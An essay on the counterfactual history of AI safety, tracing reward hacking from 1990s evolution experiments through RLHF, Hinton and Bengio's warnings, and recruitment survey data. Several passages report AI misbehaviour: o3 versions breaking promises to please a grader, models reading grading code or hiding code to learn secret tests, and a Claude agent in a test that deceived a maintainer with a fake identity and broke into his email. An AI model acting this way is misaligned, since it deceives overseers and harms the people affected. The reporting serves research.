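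Yudkowsky's effect on AI progress matters less to when AI safety emerged as a field than these arguments suggest. The successes that changed researchers' minds between 2012 and 2015 began with image recognition, which Hinton's students in Toronto achieved without help from Thiel, Musk or Altman. Machine perception would therefore have looked almost as impressive in 2015 without Yudkowsky. His absence would have had a larger effect after 2015, partly because DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety researchers as well as people building more powerful systems. If those companies had started late or not at all, engineers at Google and elsewhere would have had fewer colleagues employed to study how AI systems go wrong.

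## Safety problems found by engineers of learning systems

Engineers saw learning systems go wrong long before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. They encountered many of the problems that AI safety researchers now study, some of them twenty years before the field began. Usually they fixed the fault and returned to their work. Their experience matters most for the wide scenario, where the whole early movement is missing.

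### Rewards that went wrong in the 1990s

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, tried to breed virtual creatures that could walk. His program scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds and bred from the fastest. Instead of walkers, it produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because a tall body moves quickly as it falls. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

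Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, tell 32 stories of this kind from people who worked with simulated evolution. In one from 1997, Robert Feldt wanted software that would gently brake an aircraft landing on a carrier. He got nearly perfect scores almost at once. The best programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle stop. In a student contest the same year, one program won games of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board by playing so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed.

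Reinforcement learning caused similar trouble. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Klassen (2016) explains the mistake with a small example in a set of university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The program loses 1 point for every step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the program gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. If it does this for long enough, it earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

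By then a general remedy had existed for years. Ng, Harada and Russell set it out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), which already described such faults as well-known "bugs". The designer gives each position *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to *s′* is γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the factor by which the program discounts rewards that come one step later. In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, so a step back loses the 3 that a step forward gained. The round trip then has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change which behaviour is best. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still teaches the method, using the example of a soccer program that keeps touching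 the ball instead of trying to win.

Stuart Russell was one of the three authors, so he was working on badly chosen rewards fifteen years before he began to warn the public about them. But the theorem assumes that the original reward is correct, and protects only against mistakes in the extra hints. Another author, Andrew Ng, later sat on the AAAI panel that was sceptical of a large-scale loss of control, which suggests that an expert could know that rewards go wrong and still see no reason for alarm.

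Lehman and colleagues write that researchers often treated these surprises as obstacles, fixed the program, and told the story at conferences without publishing it. Feldt's case did lead to further research. He went on to use simulated evolution to find bugs in software, and this work became an early part of a branch of software engineering. An exploited reward could therefore help start a field, though this one was about testing programs. Lehman and colleagues' collection came out in 2018, when AI safety already had its own researchers and funding.

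### Problems that engineers studied for their own sake

Safe exploration is the best example of a problem that engineers did more than patch. A learning robot has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and a helicopter that tries the wrong one may crash. Engineers can program it to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this works only if they can list the dangers in advance. They therefore looked for more general methods, such as judging a robot by its worst results instead of its average, or letting it experiment only where it can recover from any mistake. In 2005, Pieter Abbeel and Ng wrote about learning from an expert's demonstrations, which reduces the need to experiment.

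*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of the problems it discusses, and cites two thorough reviews of earlier research on it. People who build robots have reason to care about it, since a crash can destroy expensive equipment.

In 2013 researchers at Google and elsewhere, including Ilya Sutskever, also reported adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network misidentify them. A network could do very well on ordinary tests and still fail in ways no human would. Other researchers soon began looking for attacks and defences.

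Researchers found adversarial examples within about a year of the breakthrough in neural networks. This timing supports the view that most researchers had not cared about safety earlier because AI was too weak. But the work on adversarial examples dealt with errors and possible attacks, which can be studied without asking whether a machine might resist its operators.

### How people's judgments became a reward

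Academics also developed the main ideas behind RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which later helped make chatbots useful. In 2008, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a system in which a person watches a program act and rates its behavior. The program learns to predict these ratings and uses the predictions as its reward.

In 2011 and 2012, two research groups trained systems with comparisons instead of ratings. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had a person compare whole attempts at a task. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons of shorter pieces of behaviour, and in their experiments a computer simulated the person.

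Schoenauer had run into the problem of bad objectives himself. According to Lehman and colleagues, he once used simulated evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert said nobody with experience of such data could accept them. This may not have influenced his later research, but it shows why an engineer might want human judgment as well as a formula.

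Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work with large neural networks. It has four steps:

1. The system acts, at first more or less at random, and the software records short clips of what it does.
2. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one, or calls them equal. If the person cannot compare them, the software discards the pair.
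3. The software fits a reward model, a second neural network that gives each clip a score *r*. It chooses the scores so that they predict the person's choices as well as possible.
4. The system learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model. It then produces new clips, and the process repeats.

The third step needs a rule connecting scores to choices. The chance that a person prefers clip *a* to clip *b* is taken to be

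exp *r*(*a*) / (exp *r*(*a*) + exp *r*(*b*)).

Statisticians have used this formula since 1952, and chess ratings work in much the same way. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores.

| *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) | Predicted chance that the person prefers *a* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

If the model scores *a* one point higher than *b*, its penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, when the person chooses *a*, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, when the person chooses *b*. The software adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. Developers use the same steps to train a chatbot, with written answers in place of clips.

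Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons of video clips, made in less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. But the method could produce its own version of the bicycle problem. In one set of tests, a computer replaced the person and chose whichever clip earned more under the game's own scoring. When all the comparisons came at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, which suggests that people need to keep judging as the system learns.

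Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm took the same basic approach as Akrour's group, and that they collected comparisons much as Wilson's group had. Their main contribution was to apply the idea to far more complex tasks. One reason they gave for doing so was that nobody knows how to write a reward for a task like scrambling an egg. The other was concern about AI systems with the wrong objectives, for which they cited Bostrom and Russell.

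The practical reason would have existed without either of them. Neural networks had begun to do well at reinforcement learning only a few years earlier, so other researchers had had little time to combine them with human feedback. Without the movement, somebody would probably have done it by about 2020. Someone might then have taken longer to try it on language models, because that also required a developer who wanted to spend money on making them behave well.

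### The people behind the 2016 and 2017 papers

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues presented AI safety as ordinary machine-learning research. They described five problems with different histories, illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and suggested experiments that researchers could start at once.

| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Earlier work |
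|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this saves time | A 2012 essay on "reduced impact" by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute |
| Reward hacking | Disable its camera so that it sees no mess | Cases from simulated evolution and online advertising; theoretical research, some of it at MIRI |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out something valuable because it can seldom ask the owner | Research on learning from limited feedback; Paul Christiano's essays |
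| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | A large engineering literature |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office | Decades of research in statistics and machine learning |

Amodei and colleagues found plenty of earlier research on the last two problems, but less on wrong objectives, which cause side effects and reward hacking. Engineers had seen many examples of wrong objectives. In one, a circuit that was evolved to keep time instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. But engineers had seldom asked what the examples had in common. Amodei and colleagues suggest this may be because the problems become serious only when a system is fairly capable and its surroundings are complicated. Researchers around Bostrom and Yudkowsky had studied wrong objectives in theory because they were thinking about much more powerful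 machines.

The paper set its work apart from that of Bostrom's institute and MIRI. It put them under the heading "Futurist Community" and argued that accidents can be usefully discussed without extreme scenarios about superintelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) nevertheless describes it as the paper that turned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda. This description is fair for side effects and for parts of reward hacking and oversight, but it leaves out the engineers who had long studied the other two problems.

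At least four of the paper's six authors had some connection with the rationalist community or effective altruism by the time it appeared:

- Christiano had written a paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky.
- Jacob Steinhardt had written for LessWrong and helped GiveWell interview Russell in 2014.
- Chris Olah went to an effective altruism conference in 2015.
- Dario Amodei had ties to effective altruism.

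The paper shows no similar connection for John Schulman or Dan Mané, though it would not necessarily mention one. The acknowledgements include both effective altruists, Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, and senior engineers at Google, Peter Norvig and Jeff Dean.

Connections to the movement do not prove that it inspired "Concrete Problems in AI Safety." Some of the paper's authors had seen for themselves that speech-recognition software trained on clear recordings could assign high confidence to wrong transcriptions when there was background noise. Amodei had worked on such software. He and Olah were skilled machine-learning researchers who would probably have studied some of these failures without the movement. This is harder to believe of Christiano, whose essays supplied much of the paper's section on oversight.

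Christiano and Amodei also co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback with four other people. One of them, Jan Leike, had worked at Bostrom's institute. Another, Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, had probably taken some of his concern about AI from Yudkowsky. It is not clear from the paper how the other two, Tom Brown and Miljan Martic, came to the subject. Without the movement, these two papers would have lacked several of their authors, although other researchers had already developed many of the methods the papers used.

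### Would companies have paid for safety anyway?

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to the same conference as Olah and worried in an article that effective altruists were neglecting poor people and animals for a technology that did not exist. In a 2026 essay, he wrote that he had been badly wrong and that people he had met there had gone on to do important work. By his account, Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers internally.

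One reader replied that Matthews had shown only that these people were right about AI progress, and that they might have made little difference to safety. The reader argued that *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) had already taught the public about dangerous machines. The reader also thought companies would have paid for interpretability because customers do not want a black box, and for tests of bad behaviour because customers want reliable products. Governments might have set up AI safety institutes because of faked pornography and the threat to jobs. The reader admitted knowing little about what AI safety researchers do.

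The films are weak evidence. They were famous for decades without leading anyone to start a research field, and Russell blamed science fiction for making the subject less respectable. They may later have made the danger easier to explain to politicians, but they did not give researchers a problem to work on.

The argument about companies is much better. Amodei and colleagues give an example from advertising. A program that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, so a brief success can give one advertisement a permanent lead. If the results are obviously bad, the company loses some revenue and then corrects or replaces the program, without needing a philosophy of superintelligence. RLHF is an even stronger example, because it improved a product that people would pay for.

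But companies have less reason to act when a fault is hard to see, or when correcting it makes the product less useful. Roytburg and Miller argue that markets strongly favour capability over restraint, because profits depend more directly on capability. A customer can easily notice a chatbot's rude answer, but would find it much harder to tell that the chatbot behaves well only because it has learned what its testers reward.

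Others in the debate replied that the timing and staffing of the work had depended on motivated people, many of whom took lower-paid or less glamorous jobs to do it. One of them conceded that some of the work would have happened anyway, but said that doing it earlier was still valuable. In another participant's rough count of citations to recent interpretability papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of everyone else.

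The count is some evidence against a purely commercial explanation of interpretability research. If customers' dislike of black boxes were the main reason for this research, large companies selling similar products should do similar amounts of it. Anthropic, which Olah co-founded, does more than expected for its size. However, citations partly measure fame, and the count did not cover companies' unpublished work.

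Researchers in AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as bias, shared companies' and safety researchers' interest in how models work. They wanted automated decisions to be understandable to the people they affect. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety and 2,959 as purely about ethics, and more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one group. Without the early movement, the ethics researchers would probably still have asked for transparency, but they would have had less reason to look for a model's hidden goals.

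### Would anyone have noticed a model that pleases its grader?

Engineers can discover a hidden fault by accident when it spoils something they are measuring. Charles Ofria, who studies simulated evolution, once tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. Ofria eventually found that the surviving organisms were "playing dead", as Lehman and colleagues put it, by not copying themselves at all when they received the inputs he used in the test.

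Ofria noticed the fault because a number that should have stayed constant went up, not because he was worried about deceptive machines. The same kind of fault would be harder to find in a system built to score well, since its scores would look the way its developers hoped.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) is a study of this problem from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and the model may learn to do either what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

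To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

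They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

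The later version's honesty depended largely on what the grader supposedly wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their results cover only the tasks they tested, and the invented documents may have favoured one side in ways they did not detect. But when they tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, it correctly identified that party on short programming tasks.

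A developer with no interest in AI safety would have noticed some of this cheating. On tests designed to bring it out, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in their written reasoning about 30% of the time, and some opened the grading program to read it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Companies want working software, so they have a commercial reason to stop such cheating.

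They would have been less likely to find the general tendency behind it. The obvious test is to tell a model in its instructions that the grader rewards something other than what the users want, and see which it follows. But Højmark and colleagues show that models sometimes recognise this as a test and do what the users want for that reason, so a developer who tried it might have got a reassuring answer and stopped there. A model may also be influenced by its grader without mentioning it. Anthropic found internal signs of this in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, including episodes where neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

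Højmark and colleagues knew what to look for partly because people in the movement had already described it. They cite Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy on models that seek reward, and a 2019 paper, written partly at MIRI, on models that behave well in training to serve their own purposes. Other people could have had these ideas after seeing enough models cheat. Medical researchers, for example, found in 2018 that a program for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. A hospital can discover that mistake by trying the program on another hospital's patients, but there is no equally simple check for a model that adapts to whoever is grading it.

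If engineers had been the only source of AI safety, the field would have had perhaps a one in twenty chance of meeting the four conditions by 2015. By about 2020, engineers would probably have built a sizeable field devoted to making learning systems reliable, with its own terms, conferences and company funding. Research on whether people could lose control of such systems would more likely have begun in the 2020s, after models started cheating in ways developers could see.

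## The warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

If nobody had founded AI safety earlier, AI would eventually have become good enough to alarm the people who had made it possible. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal became alarmed in early 2023. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most famous prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Their change of mind suggests that the field would have started by 2023 at the latest, provided they would have become alarmed without the twenty years of work that others had already done on AI safety.

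### What they thought before 2022

Hinton met Bostrom at a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, where a reporter for The New Yorker overheard them. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research in that case, and Hinton admitted that he found the prospect of discovery "too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared the question to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said babies can because biology makes their mothers care, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

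Hinton doubted that people could control a superior machine eight years before he warned the public about it. He did little about it because he thought the machine was more than fifty years away. He took seriously the dangers of how people would use AI. According to *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he loathed autonomous weapons, had left a job in the United States over government funding of AI, and worried about fake news from leaders such as Vladimir Putin. He told Lazarus, "I'd always kind of ignored the existential threat."

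Bengio had looked at the arguments more closely. In August 2023 he described his change of mind in a blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read and evaluated Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He understood Russell's case that people might lose control of superhuman machines, and it made him more aware of the risk. But he still believed that AI research was on a good course and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons. He had already helped produce the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for developing AI responsibly.

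Bengio gives several reasons for having set the argument aside. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He also assumed that human-level AI would work differently from existing systems, so safety measures would be hard to design in advance. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, but he continued with his own work.

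This is unusually good evidence about what arguments could achieve before AI improved. A leading academic had explained the danger in a book, and a colleague read it carefully, found it reasonable, and carried on as before. This supports the view that the early warnings failed largely because AI was too weak.

### What changed their minds

Hinton told Lazarus that he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny. He also came to think that digital minds have an advantage over brains, after assuming for 49 of his 50 years in the field that his networks were poor imitations of brains. Many copies of one network can run on different computers, learn from different material, and share what they have learned by exchanging connection strengths, while people have to put their knowledge into sentences to share it.

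Bengio, who credits Hinton with explaining this advantage well, gives the speed of human speech as 39 bits a second. Suppose a network has a trillion connections and uses 16 bits to store the strength of each. Computers in a data centre could exchange all 16 trillion bits in minutes, but a person talking without a break would need about 13,000 years to convey them.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He told Lazarus that he was finding technical work harder, that his praise of Google would be more credible once he had left, and that employees of any organisation censor themselves, whereas he wanted to say what he believed. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that two days after the news broke, Hinton told a conference he was sounding the alarm but had no "nice, simple solution".

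Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 was then clearly better at reasoning. Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked something they needed for deliberate reasoning, yet OpenAI had probably made this progress mostly with more computing power and data. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

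Hinton dates his change of mind to a realisation about hardware, and Bengio dates his to two products. Neither mentions a new argument about alignment as the cause. People can misremember why they changed their minds, but both men gave these accounts within months, and neither account is self-flattering.

LeCun had won the same prize and was Meta's chief AI scientist, but the New Statesman reported in 2023 that he thought such fears were entirely unfounded. Capable models alone therefore did not convince every expert. But a field can begin once some experts are convinced, and by the summer the models had convinced two of the three prizewinners.

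### Where their arguments came from

Once Hinton and Bengio were worried, they had to explain how an AI might do harm. They may have relied on the earlier AI safety movement much more for this explanation than for the worry itself.

Hinton's main argument was a version of instrumental convergence. He expected AI systems to seek power early on, "because that makes everything else easier". He illustrated this to Lazarus with the example of a baby who drops a spoon so that his mother will pick it up, then does it again. The baby is learning to control his mother, and control will help him get whatever he wants later.

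Hinton named neither Omohundro nor Bostrom. The idea is simple enough that he may have found it himself while watching a child. But he had talked with Bostrom, and in 2015 had signed the open letter that Russell drafted, so he could also have picked it up without remembering where. He also argued from evolution that if several AIs compete, the one that makes the most copies of itself will win, and being nice to people may not help it do that. Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher, had published a paper on natural selection among AIs two months earlier.

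In a 2025 podcast interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Hinton said he had been slow to see that AI might become smarter than people, and that others had recognised the risk twenty years before. That would be about 2005, when few people besides Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked on it full time. But Hinton mentioned Yudkowsky by name only to disagree with him. He called it extreme to be certain, as Yudkowsky was, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, or to be confident, as LeCun was, that people would stay in charge. He said his own gut feeling was that there was a 10 to 20% chance AI would wipe us out. Nothing in the interview suggests that he learned his arguments from Yudkowsky.

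Bengio left a better record of his reasoning than Hinton did. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (Bengio, 2023) makes much the same case as Bostrom, but starts from biology. Bengio argued that brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, and that developers already know how to train systems that pursue goals. This part of the argument does not depend on the AI safety movement. But he openly relied on the movement to support his claim that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system safe goals, citing "over two decades of work in AI safety". In 2003, the Singularity Institute was almost the only organisation doing such work, though Bengio may not have had it in mind, since he linked the claim to Wikipedia's article on alignment.

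The post cites Russell, Bostrom, Hendrycks, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute, but not Yudkowsky. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which followed soon after, Bengio attributes instrumental convergence to "the AI safety literature". He thanks Russell and Hendrycks for comments, along with Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI, and Shahar Avin, from the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn co-founded. In his August post he thanks two more safety researchers, David Krueger and Sören Mindermann. He also urges his colleagues there to ask "what if we succeed?", which is nearly the question in Russell's textbook.

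Bengio says he began to read more about AI safety only after the language models had alarmed him. He then concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Without the movement, he would still have been alarmed, but he would have found much less to read. Yudkowsky influenced Bengio indirectly, through people who had learned from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and Bengio could have been unaware of most of that influence.

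### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The newsletter Obsolete describes them as the lead signatories, followed by Sam Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies. More than 100 professors signed, according to Bengio.

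The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit run by Hendrycks and partly funded by Open Philanthropy, published the statement. Two months earlier, Bengio had signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, another of Tallinn's organisations, asking developers to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4. So the movement supplied the text of both documents and the staff who collected signatures, while Hinton and Bengio added scientific standing that nobody in the movement had.

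Hinton and Bengio built their reputations independently of Yudkowsky and would have found an audience by themselves. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* recounts that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, took Hinton to dinner and talked with him for two and a half hours. Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission phoned him. Without the Center for AI Safety, the two men would still have given interviews, but hundreds of experts might not have agreed on one sentence so quickly, or on using the word "extinction".

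### Would they have warned of extinction anyway?

Without earlier work on AI safety, Hinton and Bengio might have warned mainly about disinformation, lost jobs and weapons. Both had worried about some of these for years. Even in 2023, Hinton's immediate concern was that fake text, pictures and videos would flood the internet, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. When asked that March whether AI could wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable".

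Hinton would probably have gone further eventually. His argument about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones hardly changed between 2015 and 2026, but his estimate of how long it would be before this mattered fell from at least 55 years to perhaps 5 or 20. Someone who already believes that people could not control a more intelligent machine does not need a theory of alignment to be frightened when he learns that one may arrive soon. There is perhaps a three in four chance that Hinton would have spoken publicly about AI replacing humanity within a year of seeing such models.

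Bengio's case is harder to judge. He writes that he thought first about people misusing language models in ways that harm democracy and national security, and then about losing control of the models. In what he calls the simplest scenario, a "genocidal" person might tell a powerful AI to destroy humanity, which does not require the AI to have goals of its own.

The poll in Bengio's FAQ gives a way to see how much of his alarm could come from misuse alone. He asks readers for four probabilities:

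- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- *C*: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will protect us.

Treating *B* and *C* as independent, the chance of catastrophe is

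*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*).

If all four are 50%, this comes to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. Someone who had never considered misalignment would leave out *C* and get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show that misuse alone could have been enough to make Bengio warn of catastrophe. Worrying only about misuse would have led him to different remedies, though, because limiting who can use powerful AI helps against a murderer but does little about an AI its own makers cannot control.

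Both men could also have found the idea of a disobedient machine outside the movement. Hinton quoted HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, when Lazarus asked about unplugging an AI. Bengio's examples of instructions that go wrong include the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. The writings of Turing and Wiener were widely available in libraries. It seems about as likely as not that Bengio would have made loss of control a main theme in his first year of warnings. Newspapers would have written more about fake videos before an election than about loss of control.

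### What they have done since

Bengio moved from warning to doing research and advising governments. After an international summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023, he took on a scientific report about the risks of advanced AI, intended to serve roughly the same role for AI as the UN's climate panel does for the climate. It became the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, according to *The Montreal Pivot* (2025).

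In 2025 he also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build what he calls a Scientist AI. The system would learn how the world works and estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Without goals of its own, it should have no reason to resist being switched off. Bengio had described the idea in his posts of 2023, and cited a paper by Armstrong and a colleague on "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. He also warned that someone could write a program that asks the oracle how to achieve a goal and then carries out its answers. LawZero's first donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. In an interview with Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him, and that researchers should try several approaches.

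Hinton has mostly continued to warn. His main proposal goes back to the exception he mentioned in 2015, the mother and her baby. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) reports his hope that developers can give AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it cares for people even when it is far more intelligent than they are. Other researchers would have to find a way to achieve this aim.

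In November 2026 Hinton hosted three evenings of public lectures named after him in Toronto. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he told the audience that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He added that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

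The lecturer was Paul Christiano, a former co-author of Yudkowsky's who had worked on the technical problem for more than a decade. Hinton chose him to explain it to the public. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's opening claim of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge as people are now, and that even an American president could not stop them.

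### Whom could governments have hired?

In 2023, governments also needed people who could work out how to test AI for the dangers Hinton was warning about. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes that year and found experienced people to run them. The American institute made Christiano its head of safety in 2024. The British one hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had helped to start the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

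One of the British institute's tests, which Christiano described in Toronto, shows what such people look for. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a task. When the person who maintained the software stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second identity, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. The agent also broke into the maintainer's email, according to Field. Ordinary security staff could have traced the code and the break-in. But somebody first had to think of giving an AI agent a difficult task to see whether it would deceive people, and safety researchers had spent years thinking about tests of that kind.

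Without the movement, governments would have hired from cybersecurity, the AI ethics community and university machine learning departments. These people would have been competent, and many would have learned quickly. The table compares the field as it was in 2023 with a hypothetical field that began that year.

| | AI safety in 2023 | A field that began in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People | A few hundred paid researchers, some with over ten years' experience | Famous advocates, and many able researchers new to the subject |
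| Methods | Training on human feedback; early work on interpretability, dangerous abilities and hidden goals | Probably human feedback; good work on reliability, bias and security; little on hidden goals |
| Institutions | Safety teams at companies, university centres, nonprofits and large donors | Universities, ordinary product-testing teams and existing regulators |

The new field would have been less than twenty years behind, because much of the early work was about imagined machines and researchers with real language models could have skipped some of it. They would also have had more money and colleagues than anyone did in 2005. I would guess that they would have been about five years behind on loss of control, since the real field took roughly that long to get from its first experiments on learning systems to useful ones on language models. That is a long delay if Christiano is even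 partly right about the next three years.

### The latest date

The estimate should not rest on Hinton and Bengio alone, since either might have retired early or agreed with LeCun. Hinton thinks individuals like him make little difference. He told Zhao that if he had never worked on AI, things might have been "delayed a week or two", so he did not feel very guilty. That belief is comforting for someone with regrets, and he does not apply it to everyone. In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said neural networks would have been accepted much sooner if Turing or John von Neumann had lived longer. He also recalled that few universities supported neural networks, so the best students who believed in them came to him.

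He was replaceable, at least as a source of warnings. More than 100 professors signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and some of them would have spoken up without him, though fewer prime ministers would have met with them.

In the narrow scenario, AI would have been perhaps six months to two years behind, so the warnings would have come between 2023 and 2025. Governments and companies could have provided money within a year or two, but trained staff and common terms would have taken longer because almost everyone would have been learning the subject at once. On this route alone, a field would have met the four conditions between about 2026 and 2029. The chance of this by 2015 is practically zero, and by 2030 perhaps nine in ten.

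In the wide scenario, where models arrive about three years late as in Manheim's story, Hinton and Bengio would give the same warnings in about 2026. The field would follow around 2030, though the chance of it existing by then falls to roughly one in two. Its founders would also be more likely to start with misuse, because they would have neither Bostrom's book nor Russell's to consult about other risks.

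## Who would have joined, and with what culture

Governments could hire experienced safety researchers in 2023 because the field had been recruiting people for years. Yudkowsky's writing brought many of them in, and his websites shaped how they argued and published. Without him, some would have entered the field another way, and others would have spent their careers on other things. Some people who stayed away because they disliked the rationalist community might have joined.

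### Open Philanthropy's survey

The best figures on recruitment come from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020 to help it decide what to fund. Open Philanthropy invited people its staff and advisers expected to do especially valuable work on longtermist causes, which aim to improve humanity's distant future. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* summarises what the 217 respondents said had most increased the good they expected to do.

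Open Philanthropy scored each influence in four ways. It first asked respondents, without showing them a list, to describe what had mattered in their lives and pick the four most important things. From their answers it calculated each influence's share of the top picks and the share of respondents who mentioned it at all. For the other two measures, it then showed respondents a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places, and had them rate each one and name the three that had helped them most.

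The ratings became points:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Helped me a lot | +10 |
| Helped me | +3 |
| Slightly helped me | +1 |
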